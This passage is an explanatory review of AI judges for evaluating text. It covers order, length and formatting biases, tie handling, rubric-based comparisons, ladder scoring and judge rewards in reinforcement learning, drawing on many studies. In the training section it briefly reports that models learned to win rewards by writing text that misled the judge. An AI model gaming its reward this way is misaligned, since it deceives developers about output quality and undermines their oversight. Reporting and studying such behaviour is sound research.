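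In a test on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, researchers swapped the order of the two texts in each pair. Gemma-3-4B stuck to its choice only 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano did so 78% of the time. Yet the two models' rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across six judges and two sets of texts, consistency on the pairs furthest apart in quality correlated much more strongly with ranking accuracy (0.90) than consistency on all pairs did (0.56).

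Showing the judge both orders cancels out some errors, but not those caused by a distractor that always appears in the same system's outputs. For example, a summariser that always writes confidently will gain a little in every close comparison. Someone choosing between two good drafts has only one pair to compare, and it is probably close.

### Formatting and length with newer judges

AI judges differ widely in how strongly they prefer formatted text. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, which adds headings, bold type and lists. An unbiased judge should have called a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted version more often than the plain one by 76 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4 by 68 and GPT-4o by only 10. People showed a weaker preference. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose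 the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73–97% of the time.

The same study padded some answers to almost three times their length. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the padded versions, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. When the shorter answer was missing its ending, all five models chose the complete one in 88–100% of cases. The judges only compared answers, so the results don't show whether direct scoring would have reduced these biases.

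Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no correlation between length and verdicts on MT-Bench for any of 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They turned off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, and they caution that the result may not hold for other tasks or prompts.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare four models' summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Excluding undecided pairs, the longer summary won about 74% of the time, although winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average.

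The language of an answer can also be a distractor. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between an English answer and one in another language. When the question was in English, most models leaned towards the English answer, whether or not it was correct.

### Running both orders and repeating the verdict

Newer judges can still depend heavily on the order of the outputs. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) had judges compare a correct mathematical proof with a faulty one. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 69.7% and 58.6%.

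A judge with almost no position bias on one task may have a lot on another. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5's choices were only about 4 points from an even split between the two positions. On *SummEval* summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 pairs in which swapping the order changed the same model's answer. The model chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of these pairs, and the summary shown first both times in only one.

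The layout of the prompt also affects which summary a judge chooses. Zarei and colleagues found that judges favored the summary next to the article in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs. When the article came after them, it chose the first summary in both orders for only 7% of pairs and the second in both orders for 26%.

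The usual defence against position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. In Soumik's tests on MT-Bench, this rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points at twice the cost. Adding a rubric and step-by-step reasoning increased the gain to 7.5 points, and the same combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved less, and their gains could be due to chance.

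Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for other distractors, such as a confident tone, because an answer keeps its tone in either position. Tripathi and colleagues found that the judge's preference flipped in 35% of cases even though they had combined the results from both orders.

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time. The majority of 3 verdicts matched it about 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 matched it 95% of the time. For the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 verdicts to reach 90%. A model's temperature setting controls how random its answers are. Lowering it to zero cut the share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

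Repeating a judgment can't correct a bias that is the same every time. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts across repeated runs (reliability 0.992), yet it had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested. An evaluator should therefore vary the prompt as well as repeat it. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

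### What happens when a judge may call a tie

Allowing an AI judge to declare ties can make its verdicts less consistent, even though it spares the judge from having to choose between near-equals. Zarei and colleagues compared three procedures on summaries of equal length. In one, the judge had to choose the better summary. In another, it could also answer "Equal". In the third, it first wrote an analysis of the summaries on four criteria, then compared them on each criterion and could again answer "Equal".

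The table shows how often the two orders gave different results when the article came first. The last column is the share of comparisons in which the elaborate procedure picked the same winner in both orders.

| Judge | Forced choice | "Equal" allowed | Analysis, with "Equal" allowed | Same winner in both orders, after analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 37.7% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
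| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 39.2% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.2% | 38.6% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 69.8% | 18.1% | 23.2% |

Adding an "Equal" option made all four judges less consistent. Some now chose a winner when the summaries were in one order and called a tie when the order was reversed. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal", but having the option still made it choose the first summary more often.

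Having the judges write an analysis first and allowing them to answer "Equal" made three of them more consistent than forcing them to pick a winner, but it also greatly reduced the number of usable verdicts. With a forced choice, GPT-5-mini picked the same winner in both orders for 73% of pairs. With the analysis and the "Equal" option, it did so for only 15% of its comparisons, and most of the remaining 85% were ties in both orders.

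Those ties again raise the problem of insensitivity, since a judge that always answered "Equal" would be perfectly consistent. The study has no human ratings, so it can't show whether the tied summaries were equally good. Disagreement between the two orders also varied by criterion, typically occurring in 43% of comparisons for how informative the summaries were and in only 4% for fluency. Judges often called a tie on fluency, but deciding which summary kept the more important facts remained hard. An evaluator who allows ties should report how many there were and have people check a sample of them.

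### Keeping the outputs the same length

The most direct way to deal with length is to compare outputs of about the same length. Models often miss a requested word count, however. In the *Guardian* study, the target was 10% of the article's length, and only 7–60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within a tenth of it. Zarei and colleagues therefore used a program that counted the words and sent a draft back to the model, with the count and the target, until the length was acceptable. The longer summary then won 57% of the time instead of 74%, and winners were only about one word longer than losers.

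Shortening a summary can remove facts that made it better. Comparing summaries of equal length is fair if the evaluator wants to know which model uses a fixed space best. If users will receive summaries of different lengths, the evaluator also has to compare those. The evaluator can then report results separately for pairs where the better-rated model's summary was longer and pairs where it was shorter.

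An evaluator can also repeat the distractor experiments on a small scale before trusting a judge. For the article about the recalled medicine, this takes one correct summary, a wordier version with the same content, and a confident version with the wrong batch number. A reliable judge will rate the wordier version no better than the original and will reject the confident one whichever order the summaries appear in. If a scoring judge gives all three the same mark, length and tone didn't affect its scores, but it missed the error.

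## Comparisons guided by written criteria

Written criteria might stop a judge comparing two outputs from choosing the more attractive one, since they tell it what to look for. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) tested this on computer code, varying the criteria and the form of the judgment separately. They used BigCodeReward, a dataset of human comparisons between pairs of programs written for the same request. The AI judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, saw the request, both programs and, where available, screenshots or error messages from running them. It predicted whether people had preferred program A, preferred B or called a tie.

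| Criteria | Judgment on each criterion | Final step | Matched people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | One overall comparison | 60.4% |
| Simple list | Yes or no for each program alone | Sum of points, or a comparison | 47.5–50.3% |
| Refined list | Yes or no for each program alone | Sum of points, or a comparison | 51.2–55.0% |
| Refined list | Which program is better | A comparison | 61.8% |
| Full method | Which program is better | A comparison | 66.3% |

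People preferred program A in 45.0% of the 3,785 test pairs, so a judge that always answered "A" would have agreed with them about as often as the weakest checklist did.

Giving a comparing judge a list of criteria improved it by only 1.4 points, or about 53 pairs, which could be chance. Changing how the judge applied the list made a much larger difference. Checklist versions, in which the judge checked each program alone, reached 53.3% with one prompt wording and 51.2% with another when they ended in a comparison. Comparing the programs on each criterion, with the same final step, was 8.5 to 10.6 points better. The best checklist version added up weighted points instead and reached 55.0%.

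Ties may explain much of this gap because, as with the lawyers' rubrics, two programs can both earn a "yes" even if one is clearly better. The experiment didn't test direct scoring without criteria, so it is stronger evidence against yes/no checklists than against direct scoring in general. It also doesn't rule out separate assessments like those in PREPAIR, which pass written comments to the final comparison instead of a "yes" or "no".

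### Where the full method gains

The full method has five steps:

1. The judge model writes criteria for the request after seeing both programs.
2. It compares the programs on each criterion and answers A, B, tie or "insufficient" evidence.
3. It splits each tied criterion into up to two narrower ones, drops any that repeat or contradict the rest, and compares the programs again.
4. It repeats each comparison with the programs in the opposite order and discards the criterion if the verdict changes.
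5. It looks at the programs and the remaining verdicts, then makes an overall choice.

There are no fixed weights in the last step, because one serious bug can outweigh several advantages in style.

The judge also gets written guidance about what people prefer. To produce it, Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data and had the judge predict and explain people's preferences in it. Another model guessed why people had voted as they did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then summarised what the judge tended to overlook or overrate, in general and for categories such as games and web design.

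Splitting tied criteria added 0.4 points, the general guidance 1.4, the check for order 1.0 and the guidance by category 1.7. But even without a list of criteria, the guidance raised the plain comparison from 60.4% to 64.4%, a gain of 4.0 points compared with the full method's 5.9. The guidance is also a written standard, but unlike the criteria the judge wrote for itself, it contains information about people's preferences that the judge didn't have.

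Breaking the decision into criteria didn't remove position bias. Before the check for order, the program shown first won 44.4% of the verdicts on single criteria and the other program won 31.5%, a gap of 13 points. When Li and colleagues counted which program won more criteria in each pair, the gap grew to 17 points. Each pair had about 20 criteria, and a majority vote strengthens a bias that the criteria share. After the check, programs in the two positions won nearly equally often.

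One of the paper's examples shows that a detailed list of criteria can also miss the main point. The request was for a program that draws Rule 30, a pattern in which a cell's next state depends on the cell and its two neighbours. The plain comparison favoured program A for its simplicity. The full method favoured program B for its colours and treatment of the edges, among other things. But program A, as printed in the paper, gets three of the rule's eight cases wrong and would draw a single diagonal line instead of the Rule 30 triangle. None of the five criteria listed in B's favour covers this error. One rewards colour, which only B used and the request never mentioned. Another rewards letting the user change the settings while the program runs, though Li and colleagues point out that neither program does this.

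Summaries may benefit less from this method. Running a program often shows whether it does what the user asked, and a screenshot gives the judge something concrete to compare. A summary's accuracy can be checked against the article, but whether it keeps the important facts depends on the reader. Splitting that question into 20 smaller ones may spread the disagreement across them without reducing it. The method also needs dozens of judgments for each pair. Li and colleagues tested it on a second collection, but that collection consisted of web pages rather than summaries. Without any guidance, comparing on each criterion scored 68.0% there, against 65.0% for a plain comparison.

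### Exams where the rubric mattered more

For law exams, the criteria the model was given mattered more than the form of its judgment. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had a language model regrade final exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations from leading US law schools. According to *SoK*, the model was GPT-5 and it graded 205 student scripts. With an open prompt, its grades correlated with the professors' grades at 0.66 to 0.80, depending on the exam. With the professor's rubric, the correlations rose to between 0.78 and 0.93. Having the model use the rubric to compare scripts did not improve the results further, and neither did asking for a separate score on each part of the rubric.

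The professor's rubric listed what that professor gives points for, which the model couldn't have learned from the scripts. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had only its own criteria, so it had less to gain from using them. The scripts also came from whole classes and probably differed more in quality than two programs for the same request, which makes them easier to rank by separate scores.

The standard also favoured rubric scoring, because the model had to reproduce grades given by the person who wrote the rubric. Eric Posner, one of the professors in the study, explains in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that a more structured rubric brings the model closer to one particular professor's approach. The article also notes that detailed rubrics constrain judgment when a student gives an unexpected answer. A higher correlation therefore shows that the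 model has adopted the professor's standard, but another professor might still reject the grades.

### More detail doesn't always raise agreement

The same rubric can help one AI judge and hurt another. *GradeLegal* (2026) tested this on 71 take-home papers in German criminal law and 16 mock exams in public law. The figures below show agreement with the human grades, corrected for chance and with large disagreements counted more heavily than small ones.

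| Judge | Criminal law, general prompt | Criminal law, rubric | Public law, general prompt | Public law, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

GPT-5-mini improved greatly on both sets, while GPT-5.1 got worse on both. Adding a sample solution to the rubric raised GPT-5.2's agreement on the public-law exams further, to 0.87, but lowered GPT-5.1's to 0.36. There were only 16 public-law exams, so a few unusual scripts could change these figures considerably. The rubric prompts also contained more instructions than the general prompt, so the rubric may not explain the whole change.

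Rubrics help less when the judge has already learned most of their content from training examples. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treated the verdicts of a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, as correct and had it write a rubric for each prompt. These rubrics raised a smaller judge's agreement with it from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 to 0.61. After the researchers trained the smaller judge, Qwen3-14B, on many of the large model's scores, the rubrics raised its agreement only from 0.88 to 0.90.

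Longer rubrics can also reduce agreement with human graders. *SoK* cites a study in which this happened after a language model expanded rubrics that people had written. Splitting criteria into ever smaller items doesn't always help either. An evaluator who adds detail to a criterion should therefore check each version against some human judgments.

### Scoring a summary against a ladder of examples

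Comparisons can also produce a score for a single output if the judge compares it with examples of known quality. Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, had a language model write the examples. For each article and each aspect of quality, such as coherence, the model wrote the worst summary it could (level 1) and the best (level 5). It then filled in levels 2, 3 and 4 with summaries that fell between a worse one and a better one.

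To score a new summary, the judge compares it with each of the five examples and answers "Better", "Similar" or "Worse". The method uses the probabilities of these answers:

score = sum over the levels of: level × (probability of "Better" − probability of "Worse")

Here is an example with invented probabilities.

| Level of the example | "Better" | "Similar" | "Worse" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
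| 1 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 |
| 2 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 2 × 0.75 = 1.50 |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 3 × 0.20 = 0.60 |
| 4 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 4 × −0.50 = −2.00 |
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 5 × −0.90 = −4.50 |

The total is −3.45. To interpret it, the evaluator needs to work out what the examples themselves would score. If the judge were always certain and correct, a summary equal to the level 3 example would beat two examples, match one and lose to two, which gives 1 + 2 + 0 − 4 − 5 = −6. Calculated the same way, the scores for levels 1 to 5 are −14, −11, −6, 1 and 10, so the new summary falls between levels 3 and 4. An evaluator who wants only summaries at level 4 or above could set the pass mark at 1.

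The table shows average rank correlations with human scores among outputs for the same article or prompt.

| Judge and method | News summaries (*SummEval*) | Chat replies | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, plain score | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3-8B, G-Eval | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B, PAIRS | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3-8B, ladder | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B, plain score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
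| Mistral-7B, PAIRS | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B, ladder | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

On news summaries, the ladder did about as well as comparing the summaries with each other, and it scored each one independently of the others. But the results varied widely between qualities. With Llama-3-8B, the ladder raised the correlation for coherence from 0.35 to 0.44 but lowered it for relevance from 0.46 to 0.36. These judges are also weak. BERTScore, an older program that only measures how similar a text is to a reference, reached an average of 0.35 on the same summaries.

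When Lawrence and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a single printed answer for each comparison, the average correlation on *SummEval* fell from 0.37 to 0.09. The number of examples mattered much less, with correlations of 0.35 for two examples and 0.38 for nine. Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly newer model, reached 0.45 with the ladder and 0.32 with plain scores.

For 50 summaries of one article, the method needs 5 calls to write the examples and 250 comparisons for each quality, about as many comparisons as merge sort needs. A later summary takes five more comparisons. If every article has just one summary, though, the method needs five new examples for every summary.

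The experiments used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they tested whether the scores put summaries in the right order, but not whether a pass mark works. A pass mark also requires level 4 to mean the same thing for every article. If the model writes a poor "best possible" summary of a difficult article, a mediocre summary of that article will score too high. An editor who sets an anchor has read it and decided that it is good enough, whereas in the ladder the model decides what each level looks like. The evaluator could have someone read a sample of the examples to check whether the levels are comparable across articles.

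### Finding criteria in people's preferences

Evaluators can also use past comparisons to write the criteria. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Support Vector Rubrics* with about 36,600 pairs of chatbot answers, each with one answer marked as preferred. Asking a model what makes a good answer tends to produce general criteria, such as clarity, that both answers in a pair often meet. Sun and colleagues instead showed a model both answers and asked what distinguished the preferred one. Merging duplicates left roughly a thousand criteria.

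For each criterion, the judge sees both answers, passes or fails each of them and says which is better. A pass against a fail counts as 1 point and being better as 0.25, so the result runs from −1.25 to 1.25. The overall margin is

margin = sum over the criteria of: relevance to the prompt × importance × result

A small network estimates relevance from the words of the prompt, while importance is the same for every prompt. Training adjusts both so that preferred answers get positive margins. Suppose we compare two summaries of the recall article on two criteria. Relevance times importance is 0.5 for telling readers what to do and 0.4 for reading smoothly. Only summary A passes the first, which gives 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625. Both pass the second, but summary B reads better, which gives 0.4 × −0.25 = −0.1. The margin is the sum, 0.525, so A wins.

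After each round of training, the method picks out the pairs it still gets wrong or gets right only narrowly. A model writes new answers that look plausible but are worse than the preferred ones, and the method derives further criteria from these difficult cases. (The name comes from support vector machines, a classification method in which the cases nearest the boundary determine its position.) The bank is fixed after three rounds. For a new prompt, the method chooses six criteria without using the answers, whereas *CriterAlign* writes criteria using both outputs.

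Sun and colleagues tested the bank on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs chosen because their surface features often mislead judges. The judge was GPT-OSS-120B except where the table names another model.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Comparison without a rubric | 55.2% |
| Comparison without a rubric, GPT-5.4 | 61.1% |
| Rubric that the judge wrote itself | 59.0% |
| Learned criteria, comparing the answers | 82.8% |
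| Learned criteria, scoring each answer alone | 79.7% |
| Rubric that people wrote for each prompt | 83.1% |

On these deceptive pairs, good criteria helped far more than a stronger judge did. With good criteria, it also mattered less whether the judge compared the answers or scored each one alone. Scoring was only 3.1 points less accurate than comparing, while the gap was at least 6.8 points with the weak criteria in *CriterAlign*. The tasks and judges differ, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that comparing answers makes up for some of the faults of a poor rubric.

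The weights contributed more to accuracy than any other part of the method. When the six chosen criteria all counted equally, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. Replacing the question about what distinguishes the two answers with one about what makes a good answer lowered accuracy to 73.5%. The bank reached 77.4% to 82.4% accuracy with four judges not used in its training.

On three general benchmarks, the learned criteria made almost no difference, averaging 87.2% against 87.0% for a plain comparison. Rubrics that the judge wrote itself lowered the average to 78.5%. A mediocre rubric can worsen the results of a judge that already identifies the better answer without one.

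The learned rubrics matched the accuracy of the human rubrics but disagreed with them on 27% of the pairs, and each was right in about half of those. In one case, a user wanted a self-introduction polished. Under the learned criteria, an answer with four neat suggestions beat one that contained the revised text, because no criterion covered whether the answer had done the task. People can read the bank of criteria and add the missing one, which they can't do with a bare preference.

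The learned criteria can also score a single output, but they were learned only from comparisons between two answers, so someone still has to decide what score is good enough. A publisher would also need preference data on its own kind of summary, because criteria learned from general chat may not cover what its readers care about.

### Verdicts as rewards in training

AI developers use judges to train models as well as to evaluate them. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several outputs for the same prompt, a judge gives each a reward, and training makes the higher-rewarded outputs more likely. With a comparing judge, the reward can be the output's win rate within its group. The method then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The four summaries of the dress article would get these values:

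| Summary | Win rate | Reward after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

Win rates are relative, so they don't show whether a model is improving. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked progress in their training study by comparing their model's outputs with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4o.

Direct scores also lose their absolute level in this kind of training, because the method subtracts the group's average, but they keep the relative distances between outputs. Scores of 8.0, 7.9, 7.8 and 2.0 become 0.62, 0.58, 0.54 and −1.73, so training discourages only the bad output. If a judge ranked the same four outputs consistently, their win rates would become the evenly spaced values in the table, and training would discourage the third output even though it is almost as good as the first. However, if all the scores in a group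 are identical, the model has nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues used probability-weighted scores to get finer distinctions.

The larger drawback of win rates is that they require many more judgments. Scoring eight outputs takes 8 judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders. In Liu and colleagues' study, training with a comparing judge took about six times as long as training with a scoring judge, so they ran only a small experiment with it. Models trained with either kind of judge also learned to earn rewards by writing text that misled the judge, so a high reward doesn't by itself show that an output is good.

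A rubric reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an output meets. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a pairwise verdict combines all the criteria into one choice, while a rubric records which criteria each output met. Developers can use this record to see what a model is learning and change a weight if necessary. In the method described here, the model still receives only the total score.

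Rubric rewards can take even more computation than comparisons. The science questions in Xie and colleagues' study had 7.5 criteria on average, so judging eight outputs one criterion at a time would take 60 verdicts. To reduce the computation, the researchers used a model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained a simple classifier to read verdicts from its internal state. On a fixed set of answers, these readings matched GPT-4o's verdicts much better than the small model's written answers did (0.84 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). Training with rewards from the small judge raised the trained model's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Using an ordinary judge with 8 billion parameters raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time.

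Xie and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand on 100 answers to general prompts. The manual verdicts matched GPT-4o's on criteria carrying 90.9% of the total weight. They also matched on which answer was better in 48 of 50 pairs, though many pairs were probably easy because the researchers deliberately included very good and very bad answers. Most of the disagreements concerned completeness, specificity and clarity, which are also the hardest qualities to define for a summary.
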